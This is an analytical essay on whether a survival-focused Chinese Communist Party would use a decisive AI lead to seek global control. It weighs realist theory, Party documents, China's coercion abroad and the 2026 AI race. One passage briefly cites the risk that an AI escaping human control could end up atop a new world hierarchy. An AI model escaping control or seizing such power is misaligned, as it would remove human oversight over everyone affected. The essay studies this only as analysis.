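# Would a Chinese Communist Party that mainly wants to survive seek global control if it held a decisive AI lead?

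## What the argument claims and how to test it

The Chinese Communist Party has ruled the People's Republic of China since 1949. It has about 100 million members, it chooses the country's officials, judges and generals, and the army owes loyalty to the Party rather than the state. Foreign governments and scholars have long disagreed about what the Party wants from the rest of the world. Some think its overriding aim is to stay in power at home. Others think it intends to replace the United States as the leading power and reorder world politics in its favour.

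A newer argument, based on AI, is meant to hold whichever side of this disagreement is right. According to this argument, even a Party that wanted only safety would have reason to fear foreign ideas, economic pressure and armies. With an overwhelming lead in AI, it could easily remove those dangers, and so it would. Other countries would then end up under its control, much as if it had wanted to dominate them all along.

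Henry Kissinger, the historian and former US secretary of state, gave a well-known version of the inward-looking reading in *On China*. He wrote that American exceptionalism is missionary while China's is cultural, so "China does not proselytize" (quoted in Arjun Panickssery's *China Derangement Syndrome*, an essay on American fears about the AI race). Kissinger was describing a civilisation much older than the Party. Analysts who apply the reading to the Party itself usually add that its leaders, having watched the Soviet Communist Party lose power in 1991, fear the same end and judge foreign policy largely by whether it helps them avoid it.

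Rush Doshi, a scholar of Chinese strategy who later worked on China policy in the Biden White House, defends the opposing reading in *The Long Game* (2021). He draws on Party documents and memoirs to argue that the Party has followed a long strategy to displace American power. It first tried to blunt that power in Asia, then to build a regional order of its own, and since about 2016 it has extended the effort to the rest of the world. On this account, the Party was cautious in the 1990s because it judged that the time wasn't right. Readers of Kissinger and readers of Doshi can therefore draw opposite lessons from the same decade, which is part of why an argument that works on either reading is attractive.

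### Regime security, decisive advantage and global control

Regime security means the survival of a ruling group in power, which can be separate from the safety of the country or its people. The Soviet Communist Party lost power in 1991 without a foreign invasion. Iraq lost a war and most of its trade that same year, but Saddam Hussein stayed in office for another twelve years. A security-seeking state values expansion only as a means to safety. The argument is about a security-seeking state whose rulers define security as keeping themselves in power.

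The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the term "decisive strategic advantage". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) cites the usual definition, a position of superiority "sufficient to allow an agent to achieve complete world domination". *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) adopts a stricter definition from forthcoming work by Coates, under which the holder must be able to get the results it wants "across all levers of power" and its supremacy must last indefinitely. A state with a two-year window in which it could disarm everyone else would arguably meet Bostrom's definition, but it would meet the stricter one only if it could also keep its supremacy afterwards.

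The stricter sense suits a question about survival, since temporary supremacy gives a regime little safety. A decisive AI advantage here means a lead large enough for its holder to get its way against all rivals and to keep that position. Patell and Guest doubt that such a lead is possible. The definition assumes that the Party keeps control of its own AI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a state with a decisive lead could turn world politics from anarchy, in which no authority stands above states, into hierarchy, but that an AI that escaped human control might end up at the top of that hierarchy instead.

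A government may have a decisive advantage without using it. Bostrom uses a separate term, "singleton", for a world order in which a single decision-making agency at the top can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy. For a ruling party, the ability to prevent any such threat is close to perfect regime security. Anyone who makes the argument has to show why a party that had a decisive advantage, and wanted only regime security, would go on to build a singleton.

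Global control means lasting power to overrule other major states on matters they regard as vital. It does not require governors or garrisons, so it helps to place possible outcomes on a scale.

| Step | What the Party could do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Safety at home | Rule China without fear that any foreign power could bring it down | Foreign broadcasts, sanctions and armies no longer endanger it |
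| 2. Regional dominance | Make its neighbours defer to it on security | American forces leave Japan and South Korea |
| 3. Veto over rivals' weapons and AI | Decide which arsenals and AI systems other states may have | The United States dismantles missiles and closes AI laboratories on demand |
| 4. Dictating foreign policies that touch the Party's security | Decide other states' alliances, sanctions and treatment of Chinese exiles | European governments hand over dissidents |
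| 5. Direct rule | Appoint foreign governments and write their domestic laws | Washington takes orders on taxes and schools |

Global control begins at the third step, if the Party applies the veto worldwide. A veto over Vietnam's missiles alone would still be regional dominance. The threshold belongs at this step because a great power that has lost its deterrent and its best technology can do little to refuse further demands. Some readers will think it too low, because Americans under such a veto could still elect their own Congress.

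A proposal by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom Amadori and colleagues quote, illustrates the same point. He suggests that once the United States is sure of winning the AI race, it should offer China a deal in which America promises not to interfere in Chinese affairs and a non-proliferation regime follows. Aschenbrenner presents this as a route to stability. If China made the same offer to the United States, it would be roughly the third step, and most people in Washington would call it domination.

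### The five premises

The argument has five premises.

1. The Party sees threats abroad that it cannot fully remove today.
2. Dominance over other states would remove them.
3. Cost is what now holds the Party back from seeking that dominance.
4. A decisive AI advantage would remove the cost.
5. Nothing cheaper would serve as well.

These premises imply that a Party with a decisive AI advantage would seek global control even if it wanted only to survive. "Cost" covers everything a state risks or incurs by extending its power: war, retaliation, hostile coalitions, occupation, lost trade and overstretch.

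The fourth premise is already an established school of thought. Amadori and colleagues call it the "dominance doctrine", the view that whoever first builds sufficiently advanced AI could neutralise every rival's defences in a "relatively cheap and risk-free manner". This describes what the winner could do, so the winner's reason for doing it has to come from the other four premises.

An example with invented figures shows how the premises fit together. Suppose the Party values staying in power at 100 units and believes that foreign threats have a 10 percent chance of bringing it down over the coming decades. Its expected loss is then 10 units. Dominance would cut the chance to 2 percent, a gain of 8 units. If the expected harm from war, retaliation and lost trade is 30 units, the Party does not seek dominance. If AI reduces that harm to 3 units, the Party has a net gain of 5 and expands,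 even though its goals have not changed.

Each of the following cases changes one figure. If foreign dangers carry only a 1 percent risk to begin with, dominance can gain the Party at most 1 unit, which is less than the cost of 3. If dominance creates enough new enemies that the risk falls only to 8 percent, the gain is 2, still less than the cost. Cost may also be the wrong explanation for the Party's restraint. Panickssery thinks Chinese leaders see foreign expansion as a threat to Chinese identity and culture. If they count that as a loss of 6, which no weapon can reduce, the total cost is 9 and they don't expand.

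The last two premises can fail just as easily. If AI reduces the sacrifice needed for dominance from 30 to only 12, the Party still loses by expanding. If better censorship, automated policing and stronger defences could cut the risk to 3 percent with a sacrifice of 1, the Party would gain 6 from them, against 5 from dominance. This last case is especially important because the AI that makes dominance easier would probably make these alternatives easier too.

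The conclusion needs all five premises, so it can be doubtful even if each premise is plausible. If each has an 80 percent chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are true, the chance that all five are true is about 33 percent. At 90 percent each, it is about 59 percent. These estimates cover only the argument from regime security. A Party that wanted glory, or had a leader with larger ambitions, might seek control even if every premise were false. Refuting the argument would therefore not settle the old dispute between Kissinger's reading and Doshi's.

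The premises can also hold for one step of the scale but not the next. Direct rule would presumably take more effort than a veto over weapons and AI, and it might add little safety once rivals could no longer threaten the Party. A regime that cared only about survival would stop expanding its control when the added safety no longer justified the effort. The argument is therefore more plausible for the third step than for the fifth.

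The Party's own documents and conduct help test the first premise, theories of war and the record of earlier great powers help test the second and fifth, and evidence about military technology helps test much of the fourth. The third is harder to test because, as long as expansion would do the Party more harm than good, the Party would behave in much the same way whether it was holding back for that reason or had no wish to expand.

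Patell and Guest face the same difficulty when they ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use a decisive advantage to destroy them. They describe a power shift problem, in which a government's behaviour today may reveal little about how it would act once AI had freed it from present constraints. They add a type shift problem, in which leaders are replaced and those who stay change their aims, perhaps most of all when dominance comes within reach. Both problems apply equally to Beijing.

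### Three fears and a reader's reply

American politicians and technology executives often say that the United States must win the AI race against China. Panickssery collects such statements from Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Ted Cruz and others, and finds that they mix three different fears. The first is conquest, in which China overthrows and controls the US government, perhaps as part of dominating the whole world. The second is loss of influence, in which China grows richer and more admired and other countries copy its institutions as they once copied America's. The third, which Panickssery calls "Protection From Our Conquest", is that the Chinese regime becomes impossible to overthrow, whereas an America that won the race could promptly replace it.

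Panickssery thinks that most of the quoted statements express the fear of conquest, and that this fear is unfounded because China has rarely intervened far from its borders. Separating the fears is useful, especially when they are compared with the scale of outcomes. Conquest corresponds to the fifth step, direct rule, and a regime that nobody can overthrow corresponds to the first, safety at home. Loss of influence is not on the scale, because a country that chooses to copy Chinese institutions is not under anyone's control.

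That leaves the middle of the scale empty, and the argument from regime security belongs there. Suppose the Party wants only to be impossible to overthrow. If it decides it can't be sure of that while the United States keeps the weapons and AI laboratories that might one day bring it down, its wish for safety at home leads to a worldwide veto. A good part of what Americans fear as conquest then comes true without any crusading ambition in Beijing. Panickssery's evidence that China does not crusade counts against an ideological motive for expansion, but much less against this one.

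Panickssery concedes one counterargument in an addendum. A European in 1895 would have been wrong to dismiss American industrialisation because the United States had almost no army and had barely left its own continent. Perhaps countries that become rich and strong generally become aggressive, however passive they seemed before. A reader of the essay replied with a narrower claim that if China had a monopoly on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and could take over the world easily, while giving up almost nothing and with a very high chance of success, then "obviously they would do so".

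The reply is strong. If taking global control required almost no effort or risk, even a small gain in safety would make it worthwhile, whether or not powerful countries are aggressive by nature. But the reader assumes the fourth premise, a monopoly and near-certain success without arguing for them, and uses the word "obviously" in place of an argument for the rest. With superintelligence, the Party might also be able to seal China off from foreign influence with almost no effort or risk. It would then choose whichever course left it less exposed, and taking over the world would make it responsible for billions of people who had never accepted its rule. Taking over might still be safer, but that isn't obvious.

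### Where the AI race stands in late 2026

The Party is far from having the decisive AI lead described in the argument. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months.

The size of the gap depends on who measures it and how. In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated. CAISI (2026) put the model about eight months behind the frontier, while DeepSeek's own choice of tests suggested about two months. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in a popular ranking of text models. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reflected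 the reaction at the time. But in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers reported that the model performed significantly below the newest frontier systems at cyber tasks, which matter more to the balance of power than a text ranking does. Chinese state media gave a more favorable estimate in October, when China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at around 3 percent.

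By late November, the news had become worse for the Chinese laboratories. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that they could fall as much as nine months behind because of American export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's outputs. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reported that Moonshot usually takes six months between major releases but expects to take twelve or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. The chip shortage is severe. *2028* (Anthropic, 2026) cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2 percent in 2027. Anthropic competes with the Chinese laboratories and campaigns for tighter controls, so it has an interest in how readers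 interpret these figures.

Even catching up with the United States would not give the Party a decisive lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that very advanced AI may give no decisive advantage over a rival whose systems are only slightly behind. The leader may need to pull ahead quickly and far enough to undermine the rival's nuclear deterrent. The Party would have to close a gap of several months and then build a much larger lead. Adherents of the dominance doctrine think a small lead could grow quickly once AI systems do most AI research, but at present that would favour the United States.

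## What the Party counts as a threat from abroad

A Party that mainly wants to survive would be tempted to use a lead in AI to expand only if its leaders thought foreigners endangered their rule. Party documents leave little doubt that they do. It is harder to establish how much of the danger they think comes from abroad, and what foreigners could do to end it.

### Political security and the Soviet lesson

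Xi Jinping, who has led the Party since 2012, introduced a "holistic approach to national security" in April 2014, and it has been official doctrine ever since. The State Council Information Office's 2025 white paper on the doctrine, *China’s National Security in the New Era*, describes Chinese security as "grounded in political security" and adds that Party leadership and the socialist system must "remain intact". The Party therefore openly treats regime security as the foundation of Chinese security policy. Under this doctrine, the Party's loss of power would be the worst possible failure of national security, whereas Americans would not normally think that national security had failed because the governing party lost office.

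However, the government publishes white papers to make an impression. Von Sydow (2025) found in *Sources of instability* that this one is specific about foreign threats and vague about domestic ones. Most governments find it easier to talk about enemies abroad than about discontent at home, so papers the Party meant to keep to itself are better evidence of what it fears.

The best known of these is Document No. 9. The Party's General Office sent it to officials in April 2013, and a Chinese-language magazine in the United States later obtained it. ChinaFile's *Document 9* (2013) is an English translation. The document warns of seven "false ideological trends": constitutional democracy, universal values, civil society, free-market economics, independent journalism, "historical nihilism" (criticism of the Party's past) and doubts about whether China's reforms are still socialist. Most of these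 ideas had Chinese advocates, but the document blames "Western embassies, consulates, media operations, and NGOs" for spreading them and cultivating opponents of the government.

ChinaFile's editors could not tell whether the directive came from the whole leadership or from one faction. Later events suggest it had wide backing. A crackdown on lawyers, journalists and academics followed, and in 2015 a Beijing court jailed the journalist Gao Yu on a charge of leaking the text. Ten years later, ChinaFile (2023) judged that the directive had set the tone for Xi's rule.

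The Soviet collapse shaped the directive. In a January 2013 speech, published in official English translation as *Issues Concerning Socialism with Chinese Characteristics* (Xi, 2024), Xi argued that Soviet communists had repudiated Lenin, Stalin and their own history. He said that ideological confusion followed, party organisations stopped working, and "the troops no longer followed CPSU [Soviet Communist Party] leadership". He had given much the same explanation a month earlier in an internal speech, which Gao Yu reported in China Change's *Beijing Observation* (2013).

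Foreigners play only a small part in Xi's account of the Soviet collapse. He did warn that "hostile forces" inside and outside China attack the Party's history in order to overthrow it, but he described the Soviet party as already rotting when its enemies took advantage. *苏联亡党亡国的根本原因、教训与启示* (roughly, "root causes, lessons and implications of the fall of the Soviet party and state"), a Chinese study translated by the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, states more bluntly that the main lesson concerns problems inside the party, above all in its leading group. If that is right, the Chinese Party's most serious danger would still come from within even if it controlled Washington.

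Data on other dictatorships support this. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by irregular means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed 205 of them in coups, and foreign intervention removed 16, or about 5 percent. Suppose the Party has a 10 percent chance of losing power from all causes and values power at 100 units. If 5 percent of that risk is foreign, eliminating the foreign risk is worth half a unit. Attributing every popular uprising and forced democratisation in Svolik's data to foreigners would overstate their role, but it would raise the foreign share only to 26 percent, and the value of eliminating it to 2.6 units.

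But Svolik counted leaders rather than regimes, and many coups replace a leader without ending the regime. Uprisings and pressure for democracy are probably a larger share of the danger to a ruling party than his figures imply. The Party's choices also depend on what its leaders believe, and Document No. 9 attributes much domestic dissent to foreign forces.

### Ideas

Document No. 9 describes an ideological threat that reaches China through overseas media, books that exiles publish abroad, foreign charities and the internet. It also mentions "colour revolutions", the protest movements that brought down governments in Georgia in 2003, Ukraine in 2004 and Kyrgyzstan in 2005, which the Party attributes to Western money and training. Taiwan is a problem for a different reason. The Party tells its citizens that Western democracy would bring China chaos, but Taiwan's 23 million people, most of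 them Chinese-speaking, have elected their president directly and peacefully since 1996.

Foreign governments could remove part of this threat by closing their Chinese-language broadcasters and ending their funding for activists. But to silence exiles and newspapers, they would have to restrict speech in their own countries. Taiwan would remain an example unless it stopped being a democracy or became a badly run one.

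The United States recently tried a version of the first step, for its own reasons. In March 2025 President Trump ordered deep cuts to the agency that funds Voice of America and Radio Free Asia, and Radio Free Asia suspended its news operation that October. Yet in September 2026 China's Minister of State Security still put propaganda by hostile forces first among the dangers of AI. This fits the view that government funding was never the Party's main fear, but the evidence is weak because the cuts were partial and security ministries rarely announce that a threat has passed.

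### Trade, technology and money

The Party depends on economic growth for much of its popularity, and foreigners can interrupt that growth. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Most of China's imported oil comes by sea, much of it through the Strait of Malacca, which the US Navy could close in a war. Chinese banks need dollars for much of their foreign business. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves, and China's foreign reserves are more than ten times that amount.

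The Chinese text of the 2025 white paper includes admissions that other countries still control some of China's key technologies and that the economic recovery is not yet firm. The official English translation omits both. Later that year, Chen Yixin, the Minister of State Security, called foreign suppression of China's cyber industry the greatest external risk to the country's cybersecurity, according to Jiang (2025) in *Security minister warns of growing cyberthreats*. He was describing lost business and lost partners as a security threat, in the same category as hacking.

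Even if Washington lifted the chip controls, the next president could bring them back. The threat would end only if the United States lost the ability to apply such economic pressure or China stopped being vulnerable to it. China can reduce its vulnerability with little control over other countries, by learning to make its own chips, settling its trade in its own currency, and replacing imported oil with domestic electricity. Sea routes are harder to secure because ships have to pass other countries' coasts and navies. Still, of the three kinds of threat, self-reliance can do most to reduce economic pressure.

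### Alliances, missiles and Taiwan

The complaints about military threats mostly concern China's own region. In the white paper, the government accuses "certain countries" of strengthening alliances, forming exclusive blocs and deploying intermediate-range missiles in Asia. It plainly means the United States, which has defense treaties with Japan, South Korea, the Philippines and Australia and by law supplies Taiwan with defensive arms.

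Missile defence worries Beijing because it could intercept too many Chinese missiles and so weaken China's second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a first attack. When the United States installed an anti-missile system called THAAD in South Korea in 2017, China objected that its radar could see deep into Chinese territory. Beijing also stopped group tours to South Korea, and the number of Chinese visitors fell by almost half that year.

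The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that China had about 600 nuclear warheads in early 2025, so an invasion to overthrow the Party is hardly plausible. Losing a war over Taiwan is the more realistic danger. The Party has told its people for decades that it will recover the island. American intervention could defeat an attempt, and the leadership might not survive the humiliation. The United States could remove most of this danger by renouncing Taiwan's defence and withdrawing its forces from East Asia, but its submarines, bombers and long-range missiles could still reach China from the open ocean or from American soil.

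For each kind of threat, the table lists what foreign governments could concede and what would have to be true for the threat to disappear. The last column refers to the five-step scale of control, where global control begins at the third step.

| Threat | A possible concession | What would end the threat | Step this implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas | Stop funding broadcasters and activists | Exiles and foreign media fall silent, and Taiwan no longer sets an example | 4, or 5 for Taiwan's example |
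| Economic pressure | Lift chip controls and sanctions | Nobody can cut China off from chips, dollars or shipping | 1 if China becomes self-reliant, 4 if it dictates others' policy |
| Military force | Leave East Asian bases and stop arming Taiwan | No rival has weapons that could defeat China | 3 |

In its documents, the Party treats ideas as the gravest threat from abroad. They are also the hardest to remove by controlling other countries. For example, a veto over American weapons and AI would do little to stop a Taiwanese election or a Chinese exile's podcast.

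### The State Security Minister on AI

On 13 September 2026, Chen Yixin published an essay on AI in the magazine of the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator. A Bloomberg report, *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (Business Standard, 2026), described it as one of the clearest accounts so far of how China assesses the dangers of AI. Chen runs the ministry that spies abroad and catches spies at home, so he could be expected to exaggerate foreign threats, but his list still shows how a senior official sees the three older kinds of threat now that AI is involved.

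China's minister of state security named six risks from AI. The first is to political security. He said hostile forces can use deepfakes and automated accounts to spread rumours and stir up conflict cheaply, and called this "a direct threat to China's political, institutional and ideological security", as translated in China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). The others are cyberattacks, theft of secrets, monopoly of technology by leading countries, strain on laws and public order, and the transformation of war. A longer Chinese summary, 金融界's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026), reports that he pointed to Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs that AI can now find software flaws on an industrial scale. It reports that he also cited the use of AI to choose targets in the American and Israeli conflict with Iran.

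Only the fifth risk, strain on law and public order, is mainly domestic. Foreigners appear in the other five as propagandists, hackers, spies, monopolists or military rivals. But Sacha Halter, in a French commentary on the essay, *La grande peur de Xi face à l’IA* (2026), concludes that the Party worries most about keeping political control at home. The two readings are compatible, because Chen considers a foreign deepfake dangerous for its effect on Chinese citizens.

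Chen's remedies were modest. China Daily reported that they included a monitoring platform, security reviews, research on chips and software, new laws, and fair international rules for AI. None of them would give China control over foreign laboratories. An essay he published in April was more assertive. According to the consultancy Trivium China (2026), he wanted national security work to move from reacting to threats towards "early warning, rapid response, and proactive shaping". The 2025 white paper uses similar language. Its Chinese text describes an unprecedented ability to "safeguard and shape" national security, which the official English softens to "safeguard and reinforce". Trivium takes the April wording to mean that Beijing will keep building leverage over others, though "shaping" could also mean little more than stockpiling oil and training engineers.

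### What the Party already does beyond its borders

The Party acts against people outside China whom it sees as threats. Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors political rights, recorded 1,219 physical attacks by 48 governments on their critics abroad between 2014 and 2024, including killings, abductions, assaults, detentions and deportations. China was responsible for 272, or 22 percent, more than any other country. The figures leave out online harassment and threats to relatives at home, which are far more common. Many of the cases required a foreign government's help. Thailand gave such help in February 2025, when it deported 40 Uyghurs, members of a mostly Muslim minority, to China after holding them for more than a decade.

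The national security law that Beijing imposed on Hong Kong in June 2020 also applies, on paper, to everyone in the world. Article 38 covers offences committed outside the city by people who are not permanent residents, so someone in Chicago who lobbies Congress for sanctions on Hong Kong could be breaking it. By the end of 2024 the city's police had offered rewards of HK$1 million (about US$130,000) each for 19 activists abroad. Most of them live in Western democracies that refuse to hand them over. The Party can enforce the law abroad only where a local government cooperates or the target has family in China.

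Governments that offend Beijing risk losing trade. In April 2020 Australia called for an international inquiry into the origins of COVID-19. Over the following months China put tariffs of about 80 percent on Australian barley and more than 200 percent on some wines, and it blocked Australian coal, timber and lobster. The measures affected exports worth about A$20 billion a year. That November, Chinese diplomats gave Australian reporters a list of 14 grievances, including Australia's ban on the Chinese company Huawei, its law against foreign interference, its funding of a critical think tank and unfriendly coverage in its newspapers.

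In 2021 Lithuania let Taiwan open a representative office in Vilnius under the name "Taiwanese" rather than the usual "Taipei". In response to the name, China downgraded diplomatic relations, stopped clearing Lithuanian goods through customs, and pressed multinational companies to drop Lithuanian suppliers. The European Commission reported that Lithuania's exports to China in the first ten months of 2022 were 80 percent lower than a year earlier.

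Some of the Party's work abroad is more cooperative, such as training foreign police. In September 2024 China's Minister of Public Security, Wang Xiaohong, announced that the country had trained 2,700 foreign officers in the past year and would train 3,000 in the next. The governments that send them usually want help dealing with crime or with their own opponents. In return, China gains contacts in foreign police forces, which are useful when it wants someone followed or sent back to China.

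### Whether the list of threats has an end

The Party might stop expanding once it had dealt with a clearly limited set of threats, but it would have no obvious place to stop if it counted any free society as a threat.

Aaron Friedberg, a political scientist at Princeton, is close to the second view. In *A Contest for Supremacy* (2011) he argued that Chinese leaders see the United States as a crusading liberal power that will not stop until it has spread its system everywhere. If he is right, their fear does not come from any single American policy, so no single concession would end it. The economist Bryan Caplan makes a similar claim about closed regimes in general. Tanner Greer, who introduced a translation of Xi's January 2013 speech in Palladium's *Xi Jinping in Translation* (2019), observed that Xi frames threats to the system as ideological rather than military or economic.

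The strongest documentary support for this view is in Document No. 9, which says that the position of "Western anti-China forces" will not change as long as the Party rules. Official doctrine has also widened, from 11 fields of security in Xi's original 2014 list to about 20 in later official lists, including the deep sea, the polar regions, data and AI. As Chinese companies and citizens spread around the world, more events in other countries become matters of Chinese security.

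Jessica Chen Weiss, a political scientist now at Johns Hopkins University, defends the narrower view. Her 2019 *Foreign Affairs* essay, "A World Safe for Autocracy?", argues that Beijing wants to protect its own rule, has no great interest in spreading its system, and deals with democracies and dictatorships alike. Brazil, for example, holds free elections and has had China as its largest trading partner since 2009. The Party instead punishes criticism of its rule and support for separatism. Xi's 2013 speech gives her view some support, since he told officials that no model of development suits every country. The four instructions at the end of Document No. 9 also fit her view, since they concern leadership, the training of officials, control of the media and management of debate within China.

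Norway's experience is good evidence for Weiss's view. After a Norwegian committee gave the 2010 Nobel Peace Prize to the jailed Chinese writer Liu Xiaobo, Beijing froze relations until December 2016, when Norway's government promised not to support actions that undermined China's core interests. Norway remained a democracy with an independent Nobel committee. Australia changed even less. Its new government, elected in 2022, spoke more politely, and by the end of 2024 China had lifted nearly all the trade restrictions. Australia kept its Huawei ban and its law against foreign interference.

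Friedberg could reply that the Party settled for little because it could not get more. "Paying a Visit" (2013), by the economists Andreas Fuchs and Nils-Hendrik Klann, provides some evidence for this. It found that countries whose leaders met the Dalai Lama, the exiled Tibetan leader, exported 8 to 17 percent less to China afterwards, depending on the measure. The effect faded within about two years of a meeting. It also appeared only from 2002 onwards, when China had become rich enough for lost trade with it to hurt. The Party had objected to such meetings long before that, when it had less power to punish them.

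Norway and Australia are still some evidence that much of what the Party calls a threat is a nuisance it can live with, because China could have kept punishing both with fairly little harm to itself. It needed Australian iron ore but not Australian wine, and Norway had almost no means of retaliating. In both cases, China settled for a more respectful tone from the government and left the country's institutions alone.

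Even so, insisting on everything in Weiss's shorter list could lead the Party to seek considerable control over other countries. A democratic government can promise to keep quiet about Tibet or Taiwan, but it would have to censor its newspapers, universities and exiles to guarantee that they did the same. Two of Beijing's 14 grievances against Australia, those about the think tank and the newspapers, already concerned what private citizens said. Fully satisfying those two would put Australia at the fourth step of the scale, where Beijing decides how other countries treat its critics.

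## Whether a state that wants only safety should want dominance

China settled for little from Norway and Australia, but American power limited what it could demand from anyone. Realists, who explain world politics mainly by the distribution of power, have long disagreed about what a state that wanted only safety would do with fewer limits. Offensive realists think that states unsure of each other's intentions seek as much power as they can get, because dominance is the safest position. Defensive realists think that restraint usually makes states safer, because expansion provokes resistance. If the offensive realists are right, dominance would remove the Party's foreign threats, and only the expense and risk of seeking it hold the Party back. These two claims are the second and third premises of the argument from regime security, and they would hold for almost any great power, whatever its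 ideology.

### From uncertainty to hegemony

John Mearsheimer, in *Can China Rise Peacefully?* (2014), builds the offensive case on five assumptions.

1. No authority stands above states.
2. Every state has some ability to attack others.
3. No state can be certain what others intend, least of all what their future leaders will intend.
4. States put survival first, because a state that does not survive can't pursue anything else.
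5. States are rational, meaning that they are reasonably good at choosing strategies for survival.

None of these assumptions includes a wish for conquest, but together they give a state reason to seek dominance. A state has armed neighbours whose plans it cannot know, and it has nobody to call if they attack, which Mearsheimer calls the "9-1-1" problem, so it has to rely on its own strength. The stronger it is than its neighbours, the less likely they are to attack. It is safest as the hegemon, the only great power in the system.

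In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), Mearsheimer gave two reasons why a cautious state should not stop once it has a comfortable lead. Nobody can say how large a lead is enough, or forecast how strong a rival will be in ten or twenty years. He concluded that "only a misguided state would pass up an opportunity to become hegemon" because it thought it was already strong enough (quoted in Peter Gowan's review of the book for New Left Review).

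Mearsheimer expects a richer China to try to dominate Asia as the United States dominates the Americas, and to try to push American forces out of the region. He does not forecast that it will succeed. He expects the United States and most of China's neighbours to join forces against it, creating an intense security competition that could lead to war. He doubts that China will seek to conquer much, because it is already huge, and thinks it will instead try to become strong enough to "dictate the boundaries of acceptable behavior" to its neighbours and punish those who cross them. He also attributes China's restraint to its weakness. In 2014 he wrote that Beijing would be making a huge mistake to fight the American military, and that his forecast was about a later China with far fewer constraints.

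Gowan objects that great powers have little reason to fear for their survival. The victors of 1815 left France whole, and those of 1918 left most of Germany intact. He finds only one case of conquerors breaking up a great power, Germany after 1945. But his examples suggest that rulers have more to fear than states do. The victors put the Bourbon kings back on the French throne after 1814, and American occupiers wrote Japan's constitution after 1945. Defeat also led the French in 1870, the Germans in 1918 and the Italians in 1946 to replace their own regimes. All four countries outlived the regimes that lost those wars. Mearsheimer's theory is about states, but the fear for survival at its centre is more reasonable for a ruling party.

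### If oceans and nuclear weapons no longer stood in the way

Mearsheimer does not believe that any country can dominate the whole world, and he doesn't regard even the United States as a global hegemon. His first reason is that armies have great difficulty conquering and holding down another great power across an ocean. The second is nuclear retaliation. Glenn Snyder (2002), in *Mearsheimer's World*, a review of the same book, notes that Mearsheimer makes one exception. A state could achieve global hegemony if it had "clear-cut nuclear superiority", which Mearsheimer defines as the ability to devastate its rivals without fear of retaliation. Mearsheimer considered this very unlikely.

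An AI lead large enough to overcome both obstacles, if such a lead is possible, would make the exception the main case. Nothing else in Mearsheimer's reasoning would stop a state from seeking dominance beyond its own region. He says a regional hegemon already fears distant great powers, because a rival that is secure at home can cause trouble abroad. If oceans offered no protection, every great power would in effect be a neighbour. He also expects a state with a marked advantage to behave more aggressively than a weaker one, since it has "the capability as well as the incentive". On his theory, a Party with a decisive AI lead would therefore seek global hegemony without delay.

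For Mearsheimer, a hegemon is the only great power, and a state is a great power if it could put up a serious fight against the strongest one. To become a global hegemon, the Party would have to deprive other states of the means to put up such a fight. That is the third step on the scale of control, a worldwide veto over weapons and AI. His theory gives no reason to appoint foreign governments or write their tax laws. He also names a third obstacle, nationalism, which makes hostile populations very hard to occupy. It would obstruct direct rule much more than it would obstruct a veto.

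Mearsheimer argues that states fear each other because each can attack. But if AI gave China defences that no foreign weapon could penetrate, the Party would have little to fear from present arsenals, and its remaining reason to expand would be that rivals might catch up later. It could leave foreign laboratories alone if its own research advanced faster than theirs, but if it could stay ahead only by shutting them down, keeping the lead would already require global control.

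### The case for restraint

Kenneth Waltz, whose *Theory of International Politics* (1979) shaped modern realism, started from much the same assumptions as Mearsheimer but concluded that a sensible government seeks only an "appropriate" amount of power. He wrote that the first concern of states is "to maintain their positions in the system". When a state seeks more than that, he argued, other states take alarm, arm themselves and form alliances against it.

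Robert Jervis, in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), explained how states can end up in conflict even if all of them would be content to keep the world as it is. When one state arms to protect itself, its neighbours become less safe and arm in turn. Charles Glaser argued in "Realists as Optimists" (1994) that cooperation can be a form of self-help, because a state that limits its arms can show a rival that it isn't greedy and so avoid a race that would endanger both. Jack Snyder, in *Myths of Empire* (1991), blamed much overexpansion on domestic groups that profit from it and persuade the country that conquest will make it secure.

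Mearsheimer's own cases suggest that bids for regional dominance usually fail. He counts six great powers that have made one in modern times: Napoleonic France, Germany under the Kaiser, imperial Japan, Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States. Only the United States succeeded, and it had no strong neighbours. Sverrir Steinsson, in an essay for E-International Relations, accepts that a hegemon has the most security a state can hope for, but argues that bids for hegemony fail so often that a state concerned with survival should make one only in extraordinary circumstances.

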